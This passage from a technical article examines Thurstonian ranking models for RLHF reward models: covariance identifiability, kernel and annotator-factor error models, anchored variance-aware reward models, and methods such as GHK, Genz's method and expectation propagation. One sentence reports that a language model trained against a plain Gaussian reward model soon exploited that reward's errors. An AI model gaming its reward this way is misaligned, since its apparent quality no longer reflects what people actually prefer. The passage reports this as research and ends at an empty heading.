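The next version adds correlation between errors through a few shared factors. A factor could be anything on which annotators differ, such as a taste for long answers. Each annotator has a random value for each factor, and each response has a loading that measures how strongly the factor affects its utility. Two responses with similar loadings then have correlated errors.

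The most general version leaves Σ free. *Bayesian analysis of order-statistics models for ranking data* (2000) is one of several works that use this version. According to its abstract, it extends the usual normal ranking model to a full multivariate normal and applies the extended model to votes in a presidential election of the American Psychological Association.

Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt's second example needs a model with correlation. They asked 294 Spanish students which car they would rather buy in each of the 21 possible pairs of seven compact cars. Case III fitted badly and the free covariance matrix fitted well, so the students had not evaluated the cars independently. A two-factor model fitted about as well with fewer parameters. These were paired comparisons, but each student judged every pair, so the data show how one student's choices are related, which they would not if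 each person had judged only one pair.

| Version | Errors | Covariance parameters | K = 4 | K = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case V | Independent, equal variances | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case III | Independent, unequal variances | K − 1 | 3 | 8 |
| One factor | Correlated through one shared factor | 2(K − 1) | 6 | 16 |
| Free Σ | Any correlations and variances | K(K−1)/2 − 1 | 5 | 35 |

With four items, the one-factor model has more parameters than the free matrix, so the data can't determine them all. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt calculate that a one-factor model needs at least five items, a two-factor model six, a three-factor model eight and a four-factor model nine, unless the model adds further restrictions.

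### What the data can determine

A symmetric K × K matrix has K(K+1)/2 separate entries, but rankings can't determine all of them. If we add the same random quantity to every utility, every gap stays the same, and so does every ranking. Such a quantity can be correlated with the errors, which makes K of the entries arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive constant doesn't change their order either, which removes one more. That leaves

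$$\frac{K(K+1)}{2} - K - 1 = \frac{K(K-1)}{2} - 1$$

covariance parameters, or 2 for three responses and 35 for nine. The K−1 reward differences come on top of these. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of the statistical literature, draws the same conclusion in terms of classes: the data identify a class of covariance matrices, all of which produce the same probabilities.

The data determine the relative sizes of the variances of the differences, s_ij². There are K(K−1)/2 of these variances, but the overall scale is arbitrary, so only K(K−1)/2 − 1 are free. They act as squared distances. When s_ij² is small, annotators' errors on responses i and j tend to move together, so even a modest reward gap produces a consistent preference.

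Individual correlations have no such fixed meaning. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández give a formula for converting between equivalent solutions. By that formula, a model with uncorrelated errors of equal variance makes the same predictions as one where every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5 and the rewards are multiplied by √0.5. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt therefore warn that Case V's fit to the career rankings doesn't show that the students' preferences are independent.

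With three responses, we often can't tell correlation from unequal variances. Suppose all three errors have variance 1, those of B and C have a correlation of 0.5, and A's error is independent. The variances of the differences are 2 for A and B, 2 for A and C, and 1 for B and C. Independent errors with variances of 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B and C give the same three variances, and therefore the same probability for every ranking. With four or more responses, the free covariance matrix has more parameters than Case III, and we can tell many such cases apart from the larger rankings.

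Pairs contain less information than rankings, even if people compare every pair an unlimited number of times. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of rewards and covariances give the same pairwise probabilities. In the simplest case, all the rewards are equal and every pair splits 50–50 whatever Σ is. More generally, three items have only three pairwise probabilities, but the model has four unknowns (two reward differences and two covariance parameters).

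Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that the five free probabilities in rankings of three items determine the rewards and covariances, apart from the arbitrary shift and scale. Their proof can be pictured using a triangle. Its sides represent the three differences between utilities, with lengths s_12, s_23 and s_13, and the correlations between the differences give its angles. The ranking probabilities determine these correlations, which fix the triangle's shape but not its size. For more than three items, the proof fits the triangles together along their shared sides.

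A developer who collects both pairwise choices and top choices from sets of three can learn the same parameters as one who collects full rankings. If B beats C in a comparison of two, then when A is added, either B is the best of the three or the order is A, B, C. The probability of the order A, B, C is therefore the probability that B beats C minus the probability that B is the best of the three.

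### When every response is new

All these results assume that many people judge the same items, as 57 did for the careers and 294 for the cars. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies a Thurstonian covariance model to whole chatbots, which are also fixed items because each can be compared any number of times. The paper describes the variances of the differences as identifiable even though Σ is not. That is true for rankings, but with only pairwise probabilities, the theorem by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues implies that the model needs further constraints.

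A developer typically generates each response once, has one or a few people rank it, and never shows it to anyone again. For nine responses, fitting a free model would mean estimating eight reward differences and 35 covariance parameters from a single ranking. The next prompt would bring nine new responses and 43 new unknowns.

Reward models avoid this problem for r by computing it from the text. A Thurstonian reward model has to do the same for Σ and compute the covariance of two errors from the prompt and the two responses. The result must also be a valid covariance matrix for any response set, so a network cannot simply output each entry separately.

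The simplest candidate is a **variance output** for each response. The network returns r(x, y) and s²(x, y), and the errors are independent. This is Case III with the variances predicted from text. It can mark a response as polarising or hard to judge, but it can't represent correlated errors between two responses that share a flaw.

A second candidate is a **kernel**, a function that turns the similarity of two items into a covariance. Language models represent a text as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. If ψ_i is the embedding of response i, one common kernel is

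$$\Sigma_{ij} = \tau^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert \psi_i - \psi_j \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

where τ² is the variance and ℓ controls how quickly the correlation fades as responses become less alike. This always gives a valid covariance matrix, and it has only two parameters however many responses there are. Near-duplicates automatically get highly correlated errors. Whether annotators' errors really follow the similarity of embeddings is an empirical question. Two answers can differ by one digit and have almost the same embedding, yet only one of them may be correct.

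Kernels are already common in preference learning, but usually for another purpose. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) traces this work to Chu and Ghahramani in 2005. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, in which the function's values at any set of points are jointly normal and a kernel gives their covariances. In these models the function is the reward, and the kernel expresses the assumption that similar items have similar rewards. The error in the person's judgement has a separate distribution. The tutorial includes a Thurstonian and a Plackett–Luce version.

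Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, use such a model to help a person choose a chatbot through a short series of pairwise comparisons. After some comparisons, the model predicts that the user prefers chatbot i to chatbot j with probability

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu_i - \hat\mu_j}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2 + \hat\Sigma_{ii} + \hat\Sigma_{jj} - 2\hat\Sigma_{ij}}}\right)$$

where μ̂ is the current estimate of each chatbot's utility. This looks like the probit formula with correlated errors, but Σ̂ here measures what the system doesn't yet know about the user. It shrinks as the user answers more questions. Only σ², the noise in the user's judgements, remains. In a Thurstonian ranking model, Σ describes the judgements themselves, and no amount of data makes it shrink. A developer can use the same kernel for either purpose, but has to keep the two apart, because more rankings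 reduce uncertainty about the reward and don't make annotators agree.

**Annotator factors** are the third candidate. Yu and Chan studied an early version, the wandering vector model, in which items are points in a space and each judge draws a random direction from a normal distribution. The judge's utility for an item is how far the item lies along that direction, plus a normal error. A similar model for responses would be

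$$u_i = r_i + a^\top \psi_i + e_i, \qquad a \sim N(0, \Omega)$$

where a describes how the annotator's tastes differ from the average. The covariance between two responses is then ψ_iᵀΩψ_j, with the variance of e_i added on the diagonal.

For example, suppose annotators differ only in how much they like long answers. Let a have variance 1, let ψ be 1 for a long answer and −1 for a short one, and let e_i have variance 1. The difference between two long answers has variance 2, because the annotator's taste cancels out. The difference between a long answer and a short one has variance 6. With a reward gap of 1, annotators prefer the higher-reward answer 76% of the time when both are long, but only 66% of the time when one is long and the other is short.

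Annotator factors have a practical advantage, since the annotator stays the same even when every response is new. If each InstructGPT prompt went to only one contractor, each contractor ranked about 800 sets on average. If a dataset records who made each ranking, the model can estimate each person's tastes from their rankings and predict what they will prefer. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues give such predictions as a main reason for modelling correlation, and report that modelling it improved personalised predictions on several real datasets.

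### Learning the variance from preferences

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that predict a mean and a variance for each response, with independent normal errors. They trained these models on datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair of responses. The training target was the share of annotators who preferred the first response, so a 60–40 split counted differently from a unanimous vote. The model computes this share with the probit formula for independent errors, using the two predicted variances.

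As with other reward models, adding a constant to every reward leaves the predictions unchanged. So does multiplying all the rewards and standard deviations by the same positive number. Fang and colleagues conclude that preferences alone can't identify the level of the reward or the joint scale of r and s. Both the constant and the multiplier can vary from prompt to prompt, so a prompt with large reward gaps and very noisy judgements can produce the same preferences as one with small gaps and little noise.

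Their remedy is to add two yes-or-no labels for each response, which they call anchors. The labels record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold τ_1 and a high threshold τ_2. If z_1 and z_2 are the values at which Φ equals the probabilities of passing the two thresholds, then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1$$

With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that passes the lower one 84% of the time and the higher one 50% of the time has z_1 = 1 and z_2 = 0, so its standard deviation is 2 and its reward is 1. A response that passes them 98% and 50% of the time has the same reward but half the standard deviation. The thresholds are the same for all prompts, so they also fix the level and scale of the rewards, which comparisons do not determine.

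Without anchors, the variance output brought little benefit. Fang and colleagues used Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 and the MultiPref dataset, and measured accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored 71.7% and the Gaussian model 73.2%. On another dataset, HelpSteer3, Bradley–Terry scored higher, at 79.4% to the Gaussian model's 78.7%. The predicted means and standard deviations also remained strongly correlated, which suggests that the model hadn't separated quality from disagreement.

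Anchors raised accuracy on RewardBench to between 78.4% and 82.1% for models trained on MultiPref, depending on where the labels came from. But on a second benchmark, PPE-P, one anchored model trained on MultiPref scored 58.2%, slightly below Bradley–Terry's 59.3%. When Fang and colleagues used the reward models to train a language model, it soon exploited errors in the plain Gaussian version's reward, while training with the anchored versions stayed stable. A larger reward model, rather than people, judged the trained model's responses.

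The source of the anchors makes these results harder to interpret. The identification proof assumes that the labels and the preferences reflect the same utilities, but in the experiments the labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models used as judges. Some of the gain may therefore come from information about answer quality that those models supplied, and the learned variance may partly reflect their scores instead of human disagreement.

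Fang and colleagues used only pairs, so their experiments don't show how much rankings would help. In theory, rankings should provide some of the same information as the anchors. If three responses have equal rewards, each wins half of its pairwise comparisons whatever their variances, but the most variable one is ranked first or last more often than the others. Rankings can therefore show which responses to a prompt have noisier utilities, provided the network can pool this evidence over many prompts. They still can't determine the level or scale of the reward across prompts.

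## How hard the normal integral is to compute

Researchers often describe ranking models with normal errors as too hard to compute. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues, 2018) calls the normal ranking model "historically intractable". *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (Zhao and Xia, 2018) calls random utility models "computationally hard", with Plackett–Luce as the only known exception. "Intractable" might mean that the ranking probability has no closed formula, that the computation needed grows extremely fast as rankings get longer, or that the approximations are too noisy to train on.

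Computing time and noise matter more than the lack of a formula, which is the reason Zhao and Xia give. The normal cumulative distribution function Φ has no elementary formula either, but *Gaussian Probabilities and Expectation Propagation* (Cunningham, Hennig and Lacoste-Julien, 2011) points out that standard software computes it to machine precision. Both computing time and noise depend on the number of responses and on the covariance matrix Σ. For response sets like InstructGPT's, with four to nine responses, the integral has three to eight dimensions.

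### Independent errors

With independent errors, the probability of a ranking of nine responses is a nest of nine integrals, one for each utility. A grid with 1,000 values of each utility would have 10²⁷ points. But each integral affects the next one only through its upper limit, so a program can do them one at a time. Let f_j be the density of the utility of the response in place j. Set G_{K+1} = 1 and work upwards from last place:

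$$G_j(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} f_j(u)\, G_{j+1}(u)\, du$$

G_j(t) is the probability that the responses from place j down to last place fall in the observed order and all lie below t. The probability of the whole ranking is G_1(∞).

The program stores G at a fixed set of grid points. For each response, it multiplies the stored values by that response's density and takes a running total. Nine responses and 1,000 grid points need about 9,000 steps, and each extra response adds 1,000. When nine responses have equal rewards and variances, the exact answer is 1/362,880. The error formula for the trapezoid rule implies that 1,000 points spread over 12 standard deviations give this answer to within about 0.06%. Doubling the number of points cuts the error to a quarter.

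The integral is even easier to compute for three responses. If the middle response B has utility t, Φ gives the probabilities that C falls below t and that A lands above it, so only the average over t remains to be computed. In the earlier example with rewards of 1.39, 0.69 and 0, averaging over seven values of t spaced one standard deviation apart gives 36.7% for the order A, B, C, which matches the Case V figure in the table.

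Zhao and Xia assume independent utilities, and so does the normal model that Mao and colleagues fit. The recursion therefore covers the models that both papers describe as hard. Ridgway (2014) already noted in *Computation of Gaussian orthant probabilities in high dimension* that a recursion easily computes a normal integral when only neighbouring variables are correlated. The gaps between adjacent responses have this property when the errors are independent.

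Training also needs the gradient, which has a simple form for any Σ:

$$\nabla_r \log P = \Sigma^{-1}\big(E[u \mid \text{ranking}] - r\big)$$

The gradient depends on the difference between the expected utilities given the ranking and the rewards the model assigned. If the errors are independent, a second recursion, from first place down, computes the expected utilities. For three responses with equal rewards and errors of variance 1, the derivatives from first place to last are 0.85, 0 and −0.85. The Plackett–Luce derivatives at equal rewards are 0.67, 0.17 and −0.83, which are not symmetric.

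A single shared factor adds one outer integral. Suppose annotators differ in how much they like long answers, and their errors are otherwise independent. For any fixed strength of that preference, the errors are independent, with rewards shifted up for long answers and down for short ones. The program runs the recursion for perhaps 20 strengths and takes a weighted average, which requires about 180,000 steps for nine responses. If the data contain several rankings by the same annotator, the program multiplies their probabilities at each strength before averaging. Two factors need 400 runs and three need 8,000, so this approach suits models with few factors.

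### The GHK simulator

When Σ is free, no such shortcut exists in general. For a single ranking of three or four responses, the integral has only two or three dimensions, and good deterministic methods exist. The R package *mnorm* (2026) uses them by default, and its documentation advises against simulation in these cases because it is slower and less accurate. For five or more responses, where the integral has at least four dimensions, the package switches to the GHK simulator, named after John Geweke, Vassilis Hajivassiliou and Michael Keane.

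GHK checks the gaps one after another. Recall that the K−1 gaps have means m and covariance matrix C, and that the ranking occurs when all of them are positive. A standard matrix operation, the Cholesky decomposition, finds a lower triangular matrix L with C = LLᵀ. We can then write the gaps as

$$d = m + L\eta$$

where the entries of η are independent standard normal variables. The first gap depends only on η_1, the second on η_1 and η_2, and so on. The simulator takes these steps:

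1. Compute the probability that the first gap is positive, p_1 = Φ(m_1/L_11).
2. Draw η_1 from the part of the normal curve that makes the first gap positive.
3. Using that η_1, compute the probability that the second gap is positive, p_2 = Φ((m_2 + L_21 η_1)/L_22). Draw η_2 from the part of its curve that makes this happen.
4. Continue in the same way to the last gap, which needs a probability but no draw.
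5. Multiply the K−1 probabilities together, repeat the procedure R times, and average the products.

For three equally good responses under Case V, each order has probability 1/6, or 0.1667. The first gap is positive with probability 0.5. If the gaps are rescaled to have variance 1 and the first is η_1, the second is positive with probability Φ(−0.577η_1). Three draws of η_1 at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its distribution over positive values would be 0.126, 0.674 and 1.645, which give second probabilities of 0.471, 0.349 and 0.171. Multiplying each by 0.5 gives 0.236, 0.174 and 0.086, which average 0.165.

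A cruder simulator would draw all the utilities and count how often they came out in the observed order. With nine equally good responses, that would happen on average once in 362,880 attempts, so the count would usually be zero. The GHK estimate is always positive, and it changes smoothly with the rewards as long as the underlying random numbers stay fixed. Ridgway reports that the computation per draw is quadratic in the number of dimensions and confirms that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages to the true probability over many runs.

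A typical GHK estimate can still be too low. Ridgway proves that, for one family of correlated variables, the estimate's relative variance grows exponentially with the dimension. The estimates also become skewed, with many slightly too small and a few much too large. In a test on Thurstonian rankings of ten items with 1,000 draws, GHK's estimates were visibly off and varied more than those of a particle filter, which periodically discards unpromising draws and duplicates promising ones. Ridgway attributes the apparent bias to having too few repetitions to catch the rare large values. The errors in that test were independent, so the recursion would have made simulation unnecessary.

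The order in which GHK handles the gaps also affects its estimates. Ridgway recommends starting with the gap that is hardest to satisfy, which made the estimates less erratic in tests with 50 and 60 dimensions. Finding this order takes almost no computing time compared with the simulation.

### Genz's method and expectation propagation

Alan Genz independently found much the same transformation in 1992. *Digital Nets and Sequences for Quasi-Monte Carlo Methods* (2022) describes it as a change of variables that turns an integral over s dimensions into one over a cube with s−1 dimensions and sides of length 1. For nine responses, the cube has seven dimensions, one for each random draw that GHK needs. In the example with three responses, the cube is the line from 0 to 1, and the three percentiles are points on it.

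Random points leave gaps and clusters in the cube, so quasi-Monte Carlo methods, including later versions of Genz's, spread the points evenly. According to *Approximation Methods for Mixed Models with Probit Link Functions* (2021), one such method in the R package mvtnorm takes much less computation time than random draws. Genz originally claimed moderate accuracy for up to about ten variables. In *Estimating orthant probabilities of high dimensional Gaussian vectors* (2016), the mvtnorm version was the most efficient method in a comparison with GHK and others, and it worked up to 1,000 dimensions.

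Cunningham and colleagues used the method, with 500,000 points per integral, as their reference for the true answer when they tested an approximation called expectation propagation. They checked the method against exact geometric formulas, which exist for zero-mean variables in two to five dimensions, and its errors were clearly smaller than those of expectation propagation.

Expectation propagation replaces each hard condition, such as "this gap is positive", with a soft one shaped like a normal curve, because products of normal curves are easy to integrate. It updates the soft conditions one at a time. For each, it temporarily puts the hard condition back, then chooses a new soft condition that gives the same total probability, mean and variance. The algorithm usually converges within ten rounds.

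In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, expectation propagation ran 10 to 1,000 times faster than Genz's method. For boxes with one condition per variable, its relative error in the log probability was typically about 10⁻⁴ and rarely above 1%, across tests with 2 to 100 dimensions. In tests with equal correlations between all the variables, in two, four and eight dimensions, errors reached about 1% only when the covariance matrix was nearly singular. Genz's method becomes more accurate with more points, but running expectation propagation for longer doesn't reduce its error.

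How we describe a ranking affects this accuracy. Expectation propagation can be very inaccurate when some conditions are redundant, because it counts each of them separately. In a deliberately extreme test, Cunningham and colleagues repeated the same conditions up to 1,000 times. The true probability stayed the same, but the estimate became arbitrarily bad. A programmer who entered all 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses, instead of only the eight gaps between adjacent responses, would risk this kind of error.

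### Sampling the utilities instead

*A hybrid approach to targeting social assistance* puts the limit for accurate numerical integration at roughly 15 ranked items.

That 2022 paper studies rankings produced by communities and uses Bayesian inference to avoid the integral. Sets of nine responses are well within its limit, but sampling can also supply the gradient without estimating the ranking probability.

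The usual tool is Gibbs sampling. The program starts with any set of utilities that fits the observed order, then redraws them one at a time. Each new utility comes from its normal distribution given all the others, restricted to the interval between the utilities of the responses ranked just above and just below. After many rounds, the draws follow the distribution of the annotator's utilities given the ranking. In a Bayesian analysis, the program alternates these draws with draws of the rewards. Once the utilities are known, drawing the rewards is as easy as in ordinary regression.

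Monte Carlo EM (expectation–maximization) uses similar draws to maximize the likelihood. It samples utilities that fit the rankings under the current parameters, updates the parameters as if it had observed those utilities, and repeats. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia proposed using it for the normal model in 2012 and fitted the model to 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. Mao and colleagues credit this method with making the normal model usable.

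To train a reward model, one would put the average of the sampled utilities into the gradient formula above. But the sampler needs time before its draws stop depending on its starting point, and the rewards change at every training step. Still, with up to nine utilities per ranking, a hundred rounds take at most 900 draws.

### Why the logarithm of a good estimate is biased

Training uses the logarithm of the ranking probability, and noise in a simulated probability biases its logarithm downward. Suppose a simulator returns either half the true probability or one and a half times it, with equal chance. The average estimate is exactly right, but the average logarithm differs from the true one by (log 0.5 + log 1.5)/2, or about −0.14. By Jensen's inequality, this bias arises because the logarithm is concave, so an underestimate lowers it by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

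With R independent draws, the bias is roughly

$$E[\log \hat P] - \log P \approx -\frac{v}{2R}$$

where v is the variance of a single draw's product divided by P². For the example with three equal responses, v is about 0.11, so even ten draws give a bias of only −0.006. It can be much larger for longer rankings or strongly correlated gaps.

The bias varies with the parameters because v does. A constant bias wouldn't change which parameters maximize the likelihood, but this one favours parameters that make the simulation less noisy, even if they fit the rankings slightly worse. If the gaps were uncorrelated, every GHK draw would give the same product and v would be zero, so when Σ is learned, training pushes it towards making the gaps less correlated than they are.

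Stochastic gradient training, which updates the model after each small batch of data, doesn't average this bias away. Fresh random draws at each step make the errors differ from batch to batch, but the gradient of log P̂ is still wrong on average. Adding more rankings doesn't reduce the bias either; that requires more draws per ranking or a more accurate method.

In *Amortized Inference for Correlated Discrete Choice Models via Equivariant Neural Networks*, Huch and Keane (2026) show the effect in simulated data. They fitted normal models with a free covariance matrix to top choices from sets of three, five and ten items, and checked how often 95% confidence intervals contained the true parameters. With five items and ten GHK draws, the intervals contained them 89% of the time for both 1,000 and 10,000 choices, but only 60% of the time for 100,000, because the intervals narrowed around the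 wrong values as the data grew.

The next table gives their results for 100,000 choices. The times are for a complete fit on a laptop's CPU. The emulator in the last row is a neural network that approximates the probabilities.

| Method | Five items: time | Five items: coverage | Ten items: time | Ten items: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GHK, 10 draws | 3.7 s | 60% | 31 s | 60% |
| GHK, 50 draws | 8.3 s | 92% | 81 s | 90% |
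| GHK, 250 draws | 35 s | 95% | 348 s | 93% |
| Emulator | 18 s | 95% | 144 s | 93% |

These integrals have four and nine dimensions, which covers most of the range for InstructGPT's response sets. Ten draws are clearly too few, but 250 give nearly correct confidence intervals. Fewer than 250 might be enough for a reward model, where good scores matter more than valid intervals.

Noise causes a separate problem for software that estimates slopes by changing a parameter slightly and recomputing the likelihood. If each value has an error of 0.0001, a slope measured over a step of 0.001 can be off by 0.1. *On the estimation of normal copula discrete regression models* (2013) reports that optimization works poorly for this reason, even when the integrals are accurate to four decimal places. The paper's remedy is to reuse the same random numbers for every evaluation, which makes the errors change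 smoothly but doesn't remove the bias in the logarithm. Neural network software avoids the slope problem by differentiating the formula directly.

### Neural approximations

To build their emulator, Huch and Keane simulated a million choices in advance for each of 400,000 combinations of rewards and covariances, then trained a small neural network to predict the choice probabilities and their gradients. Training took 2.8 hours for three items, 4.8 for five and 14 for ten. The trained network returns a smooth approximation without random draws, and researchers can reuse it for other datasets.

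The network's design builds in known properties of the probabilities. A preprocessing step removes the arbitrary level and scale of the utilities. The network treats the items symmetrically, so relabelling them only relabels the outputs. The number of parameters doesn't depend on the number of items, and Huch and Keane trained one version for sets of three, four and five together. This would suit a dataset like InstructGPT's, where the size of the response set varies.

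The emulator predicts which item comes first, but changing its inputs would let it handle whole rankings. An artificial item with utility 0 would compete against K−1 others with utilities −d_1, −d_2 and so on. It wins exactly when every gap is positive, so its chance of winning equals the probability of the ranking. This follows from the algebra, but Huch and Keane tested only top choices, and they warn that the inputs must resemble those used in training. Rankings also have much smaller probabilities. If nine responses are equally good, a million simulated trials produce a given order only about three times, which is too few to estimate its probability accurately for training.

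*Scalable Variational Inference for Multinomial Probit Models under Large Choice Sets* (2025) uses a network that takes the observed choice and the items' features and outputs the mean and covariance of a normal distribution approximating the person's hidden utilities. The same network serves every observation, so the method doesn't need a separate round of sampling for each. The utilities must reproduce the observed choice, but picking the highest utility has no useful gradient, so the method replaces that step with a smooth approximation. The method scales to many items, but the smoothing adds a second approximation to that of the normal distribution.

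### The integral next to the reward model

Huch and Keane's timings give an estimate of how long the integrals take, which can be compared with the time needed to run the reward model. Their slowest fit with ten items took 348 seconds for 100,000 choices, or about 3.5 milliseconds per choice. This includes every pass through the data, and nearly all of it was spent on the integrals because the rewards were simple sums of two terms. At the same rate, 33,000 choices, one for each InstructGPT prompt, would take about two minutes.

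By a rough estimate, the normal integral adds very little to the arithmetic of training the reward model. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. A model with 7 billion parameters would therefore need about 10¹⁴ operations for a ranking of nine 300-token responses, not counting the prompt. A GHK estimate with 250 draws in eight dimensions, including its gradient, needs perhaps a million operations, about one hundred-millionth as many. Even 500,000 draws would add less than 0.01%. For 33,000 such rankings, a processor sustaining 10¹⁴ operations per second would spend about ten hours on the reward model.

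Operation counts can understate the integral's share of the running time, because graphics processors run large matrix multiplications far more efficiently than long chains of small steps. GHK has to handle the gaps in sequence, though it can process all the draws and all the rankings in a batch at once. A poorly written program that repeatedly moves data between processors could also be much slower than the operation count implies. But the integral would take about as long as the reward model only if it ran many thousands of times less efficiently.

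Numerical precision needs more care than speed. If the reward model strongly disagrees with an annotator, the probability of the observed ranking can be too small for the computer to store, so its logarithm becomes minus infinity. Ridgway suggests working with logarithms throughout and switching to another method for drawing truncated normal variables when the usual one becomes unstable. Plackett–Luce needs only a standard log-sum-exp function, and the user doesn't have to choose a number of draws or grid points.

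## Different assumptions that are all called independence

A developer with enough compute to evaluate the normal integral still has to decide whether a Thurstonian model makes better assumptions than Plackett–Luce. Discussions of that choice often focus on "independence", but the word can refer to at least three claims, one about choices, one about errors and one about rankings. A model can satisfy some of these without the others.

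Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) is a claim about choices. It holds if the odds of choosing one response over another don't depend on which others are on offer. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, define it by the condition

$$\frac{P(i \mid S)}{P(j \mid S)} = \frac{P(i \mid S')}{P(j \mid S')}$$

for any two response sets S and S′ that both contain i and j, where P(i | S) is the probability that the annotator picks i as the best of S. If people choose A nine times as often as B when they see only those two, they must still choose A nine times as often as B when C is also there. When no probability is 0 or 1, this is equivalent to Luce's axiom, and so to the softmax formula. IIA says nothing about errors, so choice data alone can refute it.

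Independent errors are a claim about hidden utilities: an annotator who overrates one response is no more likely than anyone else to overrate another.

Independent picks are a claim about rankings, the further condition that Plackett–Luce adds to Luce's axiom: each pick ignores the responses already placed. For three responses, this means

$$P(i \succ j \succ k) = P(i \mid \{i,j,k\}) \times P(j \mid \{j,k\})$$

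| Model | IIA | Independent errors | Independent picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett–Luce | Yes | Yes, in the usual derivation | Yes |
| Case V | No | Yes | No |
| Case III | No | Yes | No |
| Normal errors with unequal correlations | No | No | No |

InstructGPT's loss adds yet another assumption, that the pairs from one ranking are independent of each other, which none of these models implies.

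### How the claims come apart

Thurstone's Case V has independent errors but violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Suppose A beats B 90% of the time in a direct comparison, so the odds are 9 to 1. If we add a response C that is exactly as good as B, Case V ranks A first 83.2% of the time and B first 8.4% of the time. The odds of A over B rise to 9.9 to 1, even though C's error is independent of the errors for A and B.

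IIA can also hold when the errors are correlated. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, points out that adding the same random amount to every utility doesn't change any choice. An annotator's generous mood, for example, might raise the utilities of all the responses equally. Adding this shared amount to independent Gumbel errors makes them correlated, but the model still satisfies IIA, so evidence for IIA doesn't show that the errors are independent.

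IIA and independent picks are more closely related. Yellott (1980), in *Generalized Thurstone Models for Ranking*, shows that for three responses, any random utility model that satisfies one also satisfies the other. To derive IIA from independent picks, note that i finishes above j either by coming first, or by beating j after k has come first:

$$P(i \succ j) = P(i \text{ first}) + P(k \text{ first}) \times P(i \succ j)$$

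In a random utility model, P(i ≻ j) is the same whether or not the annotator also sees k. It equals P(i first) / (P(i first) + P(j first)), so the odds of i against j are the same in the pair as in the set of three.

With four responses, IIA no longer guarantees independent picks. In a simple version of an example by Yellott, two of the four responses A, B, C and D, chosen at random, take the top two places. With equal probability, the top two and the bottom two are either both in alphabetical order or both in reverse order. Only 12 of the 24 orders can occur, each with probability 1/12. Every response in any subset is equally likely to be the best of that subset, so IIA holds. But if A comes first and B second, C is certain to beat D, although C wins only half the time in a direct comparison.

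This random utility model is artificial, and Yellott proves that no similar example exists when rewards only shift a fixed distribution of errors. If two models in which rewards only shift the errors give the same choice probabilities for every subset of K responses, they also give the same ranking probabilities, even if the errors are correlated. A model of this kind that satisfies IIA for all possible rewards must therefore give the same ranking probabilities as Plackett–Luce.

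### Yellott's theorem

Plackett–Luce follows from independent Gumbel errors, as Holman and Marley had shown by 1965. Luce and Suppes conjectured that year that no other reasonable error distribution would work. Yellott's 1977 theorem settled the question for models that meet three conditions:

- Each response's utility is its reward plus an error, and the errors are independent with the same distribution F.
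- The difference between two errors has a continuous distribution function that increases along the whole line, so no choice is ever certain and a larger reward gap always makes the better response more likely to win.
- The rewards can take any real values.

Consider all the choice probabilities for three or more responses, including those for every pair and every larger subset. A model of this kind allows exactly the same sets of probabilities as Luce's choice rule if and only if

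$$F(x) = \exp\!\big(-e^{-(ax+b)}\big), \qquad a > 0$$

This is the Gumbel distribution with any scale and location. The rewards must be allowed to take any values because, when they are equal, every F gives each response the same chance and IIA holds trivially.

The lottery tickets in the earlier derivation of Plackett–Luce could carry numbers from any continuous distribution. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because with most distributions, giving a response more tickets changes the shape of its utility distribution as well as its location, which violates the first condition. The theorem also requires independent errors. If the errors may be correlated in unknown ways, Yellott sees no hope of identifying their distribution from choices.

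Probabilities for pairs aren't enough to establish that the errors follow a Gumbel distribution. Reversing the Gumbel's sign gives a distribution with its long tail on the left, and the difference between two such errors follows the same logistic curve. Reverse Gumbel errors therefore give the Bradley–Terry formula for every pair, but their probabilities for sets of three differ from the Gumbel's. Other distributions also match the Gumbel on pairs, including one by R. G. Laha whose formula fills at least a page. Yellott likens paired comparisons to X-ray diffraction, which records the strength of each wave in a pattern but not its phase.

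Normal errors are an exception. Harald Cramér proved in 1936 that if the difference between two independent errors is normal, each error must be normal. Someone who knew all the pairwise probabilities exactly could therefore identify Case V within this class of models, but could not identify Gumbel errors. Real data are far too imprecise for this, because the normal and logistic curves differ by less than one percentage point.

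Yellott also conjectured that choices from sets of three would be enough to identify any error distribution that meets the conditions, but disproved this in 1978 by finding two distributions of different shapes that give the same probabilities for every such choice. The result for the Gumbel still stands. Its proof relies on the fact that the Gumbel's characteristic function (the Fourier transform of the distribution) is never zero.

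In a thought experiment from the 1977 paper, someone can choose a coffee, a tea or a glass of milk, and then each drink is replaced with k identical copies. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. With independent Gumbel errors it does, because the extra copies raise every drink's utility by the same constant. Yellott proves that among models meeting the conditions above, only those with Gumbel errors have this property for all k.

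With normal errors, duplicating both responses equally favours the better one. If a strong response beats a weak one 90% of the time, Case V gives a 94% chance that a copy of the strong response ranks first when an annotator ranks two copies of each. Under Plackett–Luce, the chance stays at 90%. Both calculations assume that the annotator judges identical copies with independent errors, which is hard to believe.

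### How much the error distribution matters

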